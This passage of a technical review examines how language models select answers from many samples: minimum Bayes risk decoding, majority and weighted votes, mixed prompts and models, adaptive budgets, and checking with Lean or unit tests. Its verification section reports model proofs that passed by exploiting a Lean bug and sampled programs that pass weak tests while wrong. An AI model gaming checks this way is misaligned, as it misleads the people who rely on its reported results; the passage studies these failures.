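The first two terms shrink as n grows. The first is larger for large n and is proportional to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The third term doesn't depend on n. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the regret disappears unless W is zero, meaning that the model's distribution matches the human one. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) identify the same assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* and remark that few researchers have examined it.

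The assumption fails on the problems where voting fails. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, the human distribution should put all its probability on that answer. If the utility is exact match and the model's success rate is p, then a share 1 − p of the model's probability has to move to the right answer, so W = 1 − p. A wrong answer has a regret of 1, so the bound excludes wrong answers in the limit only if 2(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above one half. This is Condorcet's condition again, and it is stricter than necessary, because a vote can also succeed with a lower p when the errors are scattered over different wrong answers.

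The bound is also loose for realistic numbers of samples. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to more than 1 until n reaches about 2,850. Since the regret can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer samples, even for a perfect model. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. They also assume a utility that is the inner product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), which excludes COMET and MetricX, two of the best neural measures of translation quality. When the utility is inaccurate, their bound has another term that doesn't shrink with more samples.

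### Why diversity matters

*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the errors in MBR's quality scores. MBR scores a candidate against each evidence sample and averages the scores. The squared error of this average equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. Kamigaito and colleagues call the first quantity bias and the second diversity.

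Suppose people would give a candidate a score of 0.5. If three evidence samples produce scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, each score is wrong but their average is right. If all three produce 0.7, the average is too high by 0.2, and adding more samples with the same score changes nothing. A common wrong answer produces the second pattern, because most of the evidence samples produce scores for the same candidate that are too high by about the same amount.

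Making scores more diverse does not help by itself, because the scores may also become more biased, meaning further from the truth on average. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a term, which makes it hard to raise diversity without raising bias. Daheim and colleagues found that when they applied MBR to the combined outputs of several models, performance rose with the diversity of the models' predictions.

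Kamigaito and colleagues also state that adding samples can reduce the information the whole set carries about the best candidate. This appears to be a mistake, since the chain rule of information theory implies that extra data never reduces that information. Their warning still holds in practice, because MBR averages over every sample, informative or not, so adding samples can make its choice worse.

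### Translation gains and metric bias

In summarisation and translation, MBR often improves the score it uses as its utility. Bertsch and colleagues tested it on news summaries, using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, as the utility. MBR scored 46.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.0 for greedy decoding (temperature zero) and 43.2 for beam search. BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity that MBR did not use to select summaries, also rose slightly, from 88.0 with greedy decoding to 88.4 with MBR.

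The gain was much smaller for translation from Romanian to English. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, as the utility raised the BLEU score to 33.6, from 33.1 with ordinary beam search. Scores on two other measures, chrF and BLEURT, fell by less than 0.1.

Such results are hard to interpret when the same metric is used both to choose and to grade the translation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call this problem metric bias. The score on the metric used to choose, and on similar metrics, rises by more than the real quality does. They drew 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and applied MBR with many utilities. The table shows the results for MetricX, averaged over 14 language pairs.

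| Graded by | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

MBR removed more than half of the errors, as measured by the metric it used for selection. Scores also improved on XCOMET-XXL, a related neural metric, but fell steeply on BLEU. Grading with a different metric from the one used for selection is therefore not enough to rule out bias.

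Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. MBR with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and MBR with MetricX was significantly worse for Chinese-to-English translation. On Chinese manuals, for instance, the error score was 1.70 for greedy decoding and 2.60 for MBR with MetricX.

In one Chinese passage, a customer calls to ask whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the Chinese source. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR therefore favours invented content that reads fluently if enough samples contain it. Voting similarly picks a wrong answer when enough samples share it.

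Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. People judged one such combination significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and its error score on the Chinese manuals was 1.58. A translation that scores well because of one metric's weakness is less likely to score well on several, so combining metrics corrects some errors in the utility, but it can't correct an error that none of the metrics detects.

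Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MBR mainly improved fluency, which newer models already have. In their test, people rated the greedy translations above the professional ones. Each passage had only one rater, so individual comparisons are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Some weaknesses in a metric matter more for reasoning than for style. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study in which MBR with COMET produced more errors in names and numbers because the metric was not sensitive enough to them. A similarity measure with that weakness would count two solutions as almost full support for each other even if one ended in 84 and the other in 48.

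More recent work adjusts how the utility compares two texts. Many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the evidence swap places. Sakai and colleagues tested different weights for the two directions, using 256 samples per passage from a small translation model. The best weights depended mainly on the metric and much less on the languages. Adjusting the weights may improve the comparison, but all the evidence still comes from the model.

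### Programs that produce the same output

The advantage of a good utility is clearest with programs, because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares programs by what they do. Its method, MBR-Exec, runs all the sampled programs on the same test inputs and counts two programs as equivalent if their outputs match on every input. A program that crashes is not equivalent to any other. MBR-Exec returns the program with the most equivalents and breaks ties by probability. Unlike a test suite that passes or fails each program, it needs test inputs but not the correct outputs.

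Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to write database queries for Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases. A single greedy attempt was right 50.8% of the time on average, and MBR-Exec with 25 samples was right 63.6%. On Python problems, MBR-Exec also beat the other selection methods they tested, including MBR with BLEU, which compares the text of the programs.

Part of the gain came from discarding programs that don't run. On Spider, Shi and colleagues got better results than MBR-Exec by choosing the most probable query among those that ran, so agreement was not the best signal available on that benchmark.

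On the Python problems, two test inputs were also clearly better than one, but three were no better than two. Different programs can look equivalent on a single input. For example, a function that doubles a number and one that squares it both return 4 for the input 2. Further inputs separate them. But if most of the sampled programs contain the same bug, their outputs agree on every input, and MBR-Exec returns one of those programs.

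### Mathematics: softer agreement does worse than a vote

On mathematics problems with short answers, voting can already group most equivalent answers together, so a similarity measure can add little. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tested this on MATH-500. They turned each solution into an embedding, clustered the embeddings, and returned the solution nearest the centre of the largest cluster. A simpler version skipped the clustering and returned the solution nearest the average of all the embeddings. If the embeddings have equal lengths, this version is exactly MBR with cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

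| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B, 256 samples | Qwen3 8B, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 52.8% | 84.5% |
| Whole solution nearest the average | 63.9% | 85.9% |
| Largest cluster of whole solutions | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Largest cluster of final answers | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| Majority vote | 71.9% | 91.2% |
| Whole solution farthest from the average | 30.0% | 76.2% |

All the rules based on agreement beat a random attempt, but none beat the vote. Comparing whole solutions did worse than comparing final answers, probably because the embeddings of whole solutions also reflect wording and the order of the steps. Ontalvilla and colleagues describe the two whole-solution methods as nearly equivalent, which is true for Llama but not for Qwen, where clustering added almost four points.

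The last row shows that an isolated solution is usually less likely to be correct than a typical one, which is why MBR raises average accuracy. But that row is an average over all the problems, and the model got most attempts right. On a problem the model nearly always gets wrong, the isolated solution may be the correct one, and MBR discards it.

Similarity is more useful where exact matching fails. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes several alternatives for long answers, including one in which the language model reads all the candidates and picks the most consistent. Ontalvilla and colleagues compared that method with clustering on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Clustering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.0% with one attempt to 70.1% with 256. When the model chose the answer itself, accuracy fell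 by about two points as the number of candidates grew. For the 70B Llama model, clustering raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.1% with 64 samples, but accuracy then fell to 80.6% with 256. That fall is about as large as the variation between repeated draws.

### Adding a reward model

A reward model can bring in information that the samples don't contain, because it scores a candidate regardless of how many others resemble it. In the example with three right attempts and seven wrong ones, MBR gives a right answer 0.33 and the wrong one 0.73. If a reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.4, and the system adds the two scores, the right answer wins, 1.23 to 1.13. It would not win with a reward of 0.8 or less, so the reward model has to be accurate enough to outweigh the agreement among the wrong answers.

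Another way to combine them is to let the reward model discard weak candidates first. The result then depends on whether the discarded attempts still count as evidence. Suppose the filter keeps the three right answers and one copy of the wrong one. If all ten attempts count, a right answer still averages 0.33 and the wrong one 0.73, so the wrong answer wins even though only one copy of it survived. If only the four survivors count, a right answer averages 0.68 and the wrong one 0.33, so a right answer wins. Bertsch and colleagues describe a translation system of the second kind, which reranks its candidates and then uses the best of them as both candidates and evidence.

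Kovacs and colleagues tested such filters with quality-estimation models, which score a translation against the original text. They kept the best 32 of 128 candidates and then applied MBR. When they filtered with one metric and used several for MBR, people found fewer errors than in greedy translations for German news, reviews and speech transcripts and for Chinese reviews, but more for Chinese news and manuals. When they used only one metric for MBR as well, the results were worse than greedy decoding in all three Chinese categories. Filtering can help, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably removes the errors MBR favours.

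### Problems with no correct sample

None of these experiments has separate results for problems on which every sample was wrong. Shi and colleagues come closest, since they plot coverage for the same sets of programs, but their accuracy figures combine all the problems.

For tasks with exact answers, no experiment is needed to show that MBR has the same limit as voting, because it can only return one of its candidates. Translations often aren't simply right or wrong, so when every sample has a flaw, MBR can still help by choosing one with a smaller flaw.

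A more informative test of MBR would use problems where the right answer appears but a wrong one is more common, because voting gets these wrong. If the utility only recognises equivalent answers, MBR should also fail on nearly all of them given enough samples, by the law of large numbers. A graded utility could get some of them right, when the right answer resembles many of the wrong ones, but it could also get wrong some problems that a vote gets right. On MATH-500, where Ontalvilla and colleagues could compare the two directly, the graded measures lost more than they gained.

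## Can confidence, varied prompts or mixed models save the vote?

A plain vote counts every attempt equally, however good or bad its reasoning. Researchers have tried to improve on this by giving some attempts more weight, varying the prompt or temperature, pooling answers from several models, and changing how many attempts each question gets.

Using confidence, varied prompts or mixed models can save money by matching a plain vote's accuracy with fewer attempts. It can also solve problems that a plain vote gets wrong no matter how many attempts it counts. Only accuracy above the level where the plain vote stops improving is evidence of this second benefit, and most reported gains are just savings from using fewer attempts.

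### When weights overturn a wrong answer

In a weighted vote, each attempt adds its weight to the total for its answer, and the highest total wins. In the earlier example, 72 beat the right answer, 84, by four votes to three. Suppose the attempts ending in 84 have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and those ending in 72 have weights of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 2.4 for 84 and 2.2 for 72, so the right answer wins. But if the attempts ending in 72 had an average weight of 0.65, their total would be 2.6 and 72 would win.

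In general, let p be the success rate and q the probability of the most common wrong answer. Let v be the average weight of a right attempt and w the average weight of an attempt with that wrong answer. With many attempts, the two totals are proportional to pv and qw, so the right answer beats the wrong one if

v/w > q/p.

In a weighted vote, the right answer beats a given wrong answer only if right attempts carry, on average, more than q/p times the weight of the wrong ones, where p is the frequency of the right answer and q is the frequency of the wrong one. It must pass this test against every wrong answer. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.45, right attempts need more than 1.5 times the weight. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.4, they need more than 400 times the weight. If p is zero, no weighting can help because there are no right attempts to weight.

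### The model's own confidence

The most obvious way to weight the votes is by the model's confidence in each attempt. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had the model rate each finished attempt as 0 or 1, and used the probability it gave to 1 as its confidence. This adds only about 20 tokens to an attempt. A softmax then turns the confidences into weights. Its temperature, which they tuned on a tenth of the questions, controls how much confidence counts compared with frequency.

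On average across nine open models and four benchmarks, a weighted vote over 10 attempts was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6 attempts. When both used 10 attempts, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 70.8%.

Their example with two possible answers shows why weighting votes can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a model is right 60% of the time, a plain vote needs about 40 attempts for a 90% chance of returning the right answer. If right attempts had twice the weight of wrong ones, five would be enough. The same weighting would also let the right answer win, given enough attempts, whenever the model is right more than a third of the time.

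Real confidence scores are less informative. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the right one had the higher confidence 62.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. Suppose a signal of that strength marked 62.3% of right attempts and 37.7% of wrong ones as "high". Counting only the "high" attempts would let the right answer beat a wrong one that had up to 1.65 times as many votes. But 62.3% is an average over many questions, and confidence may be much less informative on questions where the model often makes the same mistake.

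Confidence can also be accurate without helping the vote. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and reports exactly those figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches how often it is right. But every attempt at a given question gets the same weight, so the vote does not change. In the experiments, the best-calibrated method favoured the right attempt only 52.2% of the time and saved the fewest attempts.

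In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for a rating. One of their measures averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of an attempt. They discarded the least confident attempts and weighted the remaining votes by this average. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics competitions, with 512 attempts per problem.

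| Model and competition | One attempt | Plain vote | Weighted vote, top 90% kept | Weighted vote, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

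Mild filtering changed little, and the large effects came from discarding nine attempts in ten. Filtering raised DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT by 14 points, or about four of the 30 problems. A plain vote would probably not have solved most of those four even with more attempts, because on most problems it has nearly reached its limit by 512. This is good evidence that using confidence can sometimes correct a vote's wrong answer.

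Filtering lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same competition by four points, or about one problem. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence in wrong answers. They recommend keeping 90% of the attempts as the safer choice, though doing so gives up most of the gain.

### Clues in the reasoning

Confidence seems least informative on the hardest problems. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science problems, where a single attempt was right 34% of the time. Both kinds of confidence score ranked a right attempt above a wrong one only about 57% of the time. For a smaller model, Ministral3-14B, confidence in the final tokens was higher for the right attempt than for the wrong one only 35% to 42% of the time, so weighting votes by it would favour wrong answers.

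Their alternative is to cut off the last quarter of each attempt, have the model write it again, and see whether the answer changes. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. An answer that appears in both versions gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears in only one gets 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the variant. (With 1/2, this is just a plain vote over all the original and rewritten answers.)

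The method mostly saves tokens. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it typically achieved nearly all of the plain vote's gain with 4.6 times fewer tokens, and with 21 times fewer in the best case. It also solved some problems that the plain vote got wrong. On AIME 2025, the plain vote levelled off at 57.6% for Ministral3-14B and 90.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, while versions of the method reached 61.6% and 93.0%.

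Iwase and colleagues also prove a version of the condition above for problems with two possible answers. If a sampled answer is right with probability p, and right and wrong answers reappear with probabilities r and s, the right answer wins in the limit when pr > (1 − p)s. With the rates of 66% and 22%, p would only have to exceed 25%.

That figure is too optimistic, because the rates come from problems with many possible answers, where a wrong attempt that changes its answer can still be wrong. If there were only two answers, it would have to become right. At those rates, if p were 40% on a two-answer problem, rewriting the last quarter would raise the success rate to 73%, which is hard to believe.

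A common error is also more likely to reappear than a rare one. If 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer, rewriting the endings of those attempts should reproduce it at least about 45% of the time, because the unchanged part already leads towards it. If the vote counted only reproduced answers, a right answer with p = 0.3 would have to reappear more than 67.5% of the time to win.

Longer chains of thought are more often wrong, so an attempt's length is a clue to whether it is right, and it takes less compute to measure. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give shorter attempts more weight. At the starting settings, an attempt one standard deviation shorter than average has a weight of 0.73, and an attempt one standard deviation longer has a weight of 0.27. If right attempts were shorter and wrong ones longer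 by those amounts, the right answer would win even against a wrong answer with up to 2.7 times as many votes.

The method then adjusts the two numbers that define the weights as it works through the questions. It has no answer key, so it treats attempts that agree with the plain vote as correct and all others as wrong. When the plain vote is wrong, the method therefore learns from mislabeled attempts. If the common error also comes from short attempts, the adjustment gives that error more weight. But if the method has learned from other questions that shorter attempts are more often right, it can still correct the vote on a question where that holds.

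In three sets of tests with 4 to 16 attempts per question, average accuracy was 1.8 to 5.7 points higher with the weighted vote than with a plain vote. Some of this difference may come from the attempts rather than the weights, because Parascandolo and colleagues took the plain-vote scores from other papers and generated new attempts for their own method. The results also varied a lot. On half of AIME 2025, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 79.4% with the weighted vote and 93.3% with the plain vote.

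A program can also learn how to combine several clues. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on questions with known answers. The model uses an answer's vote count compared with the leader's, its length, and how close it is in meaning to the other answers. It also uses how coherent the reasoning is and how much of it is common to the attempts that gave the same answer.

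In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. Giving each Koontz answer only 12% more weight than each King answer would reverse the result. But King was also closer to the centre of all the answers, so weighting answers by similarity would also favour the wrong answer.

On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, the ranking model with 18 attempts did better than a plain vote with 99. With 99 attempts, its accuracy was 6.4% higher, in relative terms, than the plain vote's best. On another set of factual questions the gain was 8.0%, and on MATH-500 it was 2.9%. These gains suggest the ranking model correctly answered some questions that the plain vote got wrong. But it learned from an answer key, and what it learned did not always carry over to other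 subjects. On MATH-500, its average accuracy was 59.8% after training on mathematics and 50% to 52% after training on factual questions.

### Different prompts and temperatures

Weighting the votes doesn't change the model's answers, but changing the prompt can change which answers are common. Suppose three prompts each produce the right answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer 50% of the time. A large vote using any one of these prompts fails. If the attempts are split equally among the three, the right answer still gets 35% of the votes, but each common error gets only about 17%, so the right answer wins. If all three prompts lead to the same error, that error still wins by 50% to 35%.

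In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach tested varied prompts on the 50 problems of the 2026 AIMO contest, with eight attempts per problem by GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts were instructions to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it.

| Change to the system | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Original prompt for 5 attempts, varied prompts for 3 | 40 |
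| Original prompt for 3 attempts, varied prompts for 5 | 40 |
| Four prompts, 2 attempts each | 38 |
| "Small cases first" for all 8 | 37 |
| "Work backwards" for all 8 | 39 |
| "Classify, then solve" for all 8 | 36 |
| "Write code first" for all 8 | 41, 38 and 34 in three runs |
| Temperature 0.5 instead of 1.0 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Temperature 1.2, with very unlikely tokens removed | 37 |
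| Four prompts, 2 attempts each, at temperature 0.5 | 36 |

No change produced a reliable improvement. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but scores of 40, 40 and 38 are too close to show that, because most of the changes had only one run and the unchanged system's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. The results do make it unlikely that these prompts help much.

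Nitarach says the failure occurred because a high temperature had already made the errors uncorrelated, and supports this with 19 correlation estimates, all negative. These estimates contain no information, because whenever some of N attempts are right and some are wrong, the formula gives −1/(N − 1), however many are right. The result is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, as in the paper. A simpler explanation is that the varied prompts were no better than the original and often led to the same errors.

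A higher score was possible, since the contest's organisers estimated that 20 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B would include at least one right answer on about 45.5 problems, and 100 attempts on about 49. Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. In the same system, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 31.0 problems with eight attempts at each. With 32 attempts at each, it solved only 26, because the contest's five-hour limit left less time per attempt.

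### Several models in one vote

The same arithmetic applies to mixed models as to mixed prompts. Mixing helps when the models share right answers but make different errors. Adding a model can also introduce right answers that another model never produces, as ChatGPT Agent did on FrontierMath. But a right answer that only one of five models gives will usually lose the vote.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled 25 answers from each of five open Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen models, giving 125 votes per question. The yes-or-no questions included 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 on events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They compared a plain vote with rules that used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how other answers would split.

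None of the rules was consistently better than a single answer. On the factual questions, voting over 25 answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left GPT-OSS-120B's at 80%. On the questions about future events, every method did about as well as guessing, which is unsurprising if the models had no useful information about those events.

On the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test's makers had removed questions that leading models answered correctly, so the yes-or-no questions that remained tend to mislead models. They illustrate how a majority can be wrong, but are a poor guide to how often that happens.

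One of the rules, "surprisingly popular", is meant for this situation. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 20% correctly say that it isn't. Those who are wrong expect 95% to say yes, and those who are right expect 80%, so the average prediction is 92%. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks it. This works only if some voters know the truth and expect the others to be wrong. When language models voted, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time on the Humanity's Last Exam questions and about half the time on the other sets.

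Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame errors that the models share. On 53% of the MATH problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Their wrong answers differed on the other 47%, where a mixed vote might help. The main experiment could not show this benefit because it used yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer. Such questions remove the main advantage of voting, which is that wrong votes can be split among different answers, although the paper describes them as the most favourable case for voting.

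To test whether shared knowledge was the cause, they showed the models 10,000 random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure allows for models that prefer the same letter, so these models were responding to the strings in similar ways. For example, several might choose a letter that occurs in the string. The experiment shows that different models share habits, but not that those habits cause their errors on real questions.

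### Stopping early and moving attempts between questions

Much of the computation used for voting goes to attempts that cannot change the result. Nitarach's system stopped once four of eight attempts agreed, since no other answer could then get more votes. Other rules stop when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. Iwase and colleagues found that one such rule, Adaptive Consistency, got nearly all of the plain vote's gain with about a fifth of the tokens for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025. In two of 12 comparisons, it stopped too early to get nearly all of the gain.

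Fu and colleagues also stop an individual attempt as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold set by the first 16 attempts. They stop sampling altogether when one answer has 95% of the total weight. The stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 attempts, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points.

When a question has a common wrong answer, a stopping rule mostly returns that answer sooner, as Bahuguna's agreement rule did. Marina and colleagues describe a method that accepts the first attempt if the model is confident enough in it. If that attempt is wrong, the method never samples the right answer.

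The attempts saved on easy questions can go to harder ones. In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2025) give every question a few attempts and score each attempt with an answer key or a reward model. Questions with a high enough score drop out, and the rest get more attempts until the budget runs out.

Suppose a system has 40 attempts to spend on ten questions, five easy ones that the model always gets right and five hard ones that it gets right 10% of the time. With four attempts per question and a checker that always recognizes a correct answer, the system solves 6.7 questions on average. If each easy question gets one attempt, each hard one can get seven, and the average rises to 7.6. It would rise slightly more if the system stopped trying each hard question once it was solved and used the remaining attempts on the others.

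In their tests, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 11.1 points compared with spreading the same number of attempts evenly. The gain depends on recognising a right attempt when it appears, which a vote cannot do if the right answer is rare. If a reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, the question gets no more attempts and keeps that wrong answer.

If a perfect checker removes each question once the model solves it, the questions the model cannot solve always remain and can use up much of the budget. Zuo and Zhu therefore also tested a rule that gives more attempts to questions whose earlier attempts produced varied answers. This rule gives fewer attempts to questions on which the model keeps repeating one wrong answer, including some that it would eventually have answered correctly.

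## What changes when a program checks the answers?

A sound check never accepts a wrong answer, so a system with such a check needs only one right attempt per problem, however rare right attempts are. Accuracy then equals coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, and the remaining difficulty is generating enough attempts.

A sound check may still reject some right answers, for instance because a long proof takes too much time to check. Stroebl and colleagues point out that this usually matters less than accepting a wrong answer, since the system can keep sampling. If the check accepts only half of the right answers, the search takes twice as many attempts on average. If the check accepts a wrong answer, the system stops and returns it.

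### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proofs are the clearest case of a program checking answers. Someone states a theorem in the language of the Lean proof checker, and a model writes a proof in the same language. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks each step against the rules of logic. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement matches what its author meant.

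It is easy to make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of agents for writing Lean proofs, reports 22 benchmark statements that the system proved false, mostly because of translation errors. One came from a Putnam competition problem that asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational for a given function f. The formal version used "f 1/2", which Lean reads as f(1) divided by 2. In this problem f(1) is a divergent sum, which Lean defines as 0, so the statement to be proved was that 0 is irrational.

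A false statement makes a solvable problem look impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with provable defects. Two proving models had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two.

Other mistakes make a problem too easy. An AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The mistake can also predate the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical discovery, lists cases in which repeated typos in the mathematical literature had changed a problem.

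The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a command called "apply?" report success without a proper kernel check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking program, comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and bans some risky commands.

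Such loopholes matter more with repeated sampling, because the search returns the first answer that passes the check. If one attempt in 100 exploits a loophole and one in 10,000 contains a real proof, about 99% of the accepted attempts will use the loophole.

### The limit with an imperfect check

Most checks can accept a wrong answer. Software tests, for example, run a program only on chosen inputs, so they are less thorough than a proof checker, as Brown and colleagues note.

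Suppose that right answers always pass and wrong ones pass with probability f. An attempt is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. If the system samples until something passes, the answer it returns is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. A rejected attempt does not change the chances for the next one, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes but does not make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

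| Success rate p | Average attempts until one passes, f = 0.05 | Returned answer right, f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 17 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A check that rejects 95% of wrong answers is therefore good enough for a problem the model solves half the time and almost useless for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. In the last row, every answer that passes is a false positive. A sound check would reject every attempt there, so the user would at least know the problem was still unsolved.

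The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is right are p to 1 − p. Passing the check multiplies those odds by 1/f, or by 20 if f = 0.05. To be 95% sure of an answer that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts, a user needs a check that passes about one wrong answer in 19,000.

With few attempts, the check's errors matter much less. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that N attempts give a right answer with probability

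(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the chance that an attempt passes and a is the chance that it is right and passes. The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, five attempts succeed 4.4% of the time, close to the 4.9% for a perfect check. A hundred attempts succeed 16.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a perfect check. A short trial can therefore make a poor check look almost perfect.

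Stroebl and colleagues describe this limit as an upper bound on resampling at any budget. The bound applies to systems that return the first passing answer or a random passing answer. A system could instead collect many passing answers and return the most common one. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, passing wrong answers would outnumber right ones five to one, but the right answer would still be the most common if each different wrong answer passed in less than 1% of attempts.

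### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that the original tests number only about eight per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. Stroebl's team used these tests to check each program, but counted it as correct only if it passed the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from most models, and 50 per MBPP problem. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, all now old.

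One false positive was a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It also cut off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program was meant to sort number words such as "three" and "one", but it kept only one copy of any repeated word.

The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the tests were wrong. Some models' passing programs were right less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Resampling with these tests could therefore never raise those models to GPT-4o's accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

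The difference came largely from programming problems that had poor tests. Some of the errors are also debatable, because the problem descriptions don't always say how a program should handle unusual input, such as an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expected this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this. They removed 28 MBPP problems on which the larger test set rejected every program that had passed the original tests, because the larger set was probably wrong in those cases.

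Iyengar reanalysed the published data and found that, on HumanEval, the chance that a wrong program passed rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it looks like the opposite result because the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula.

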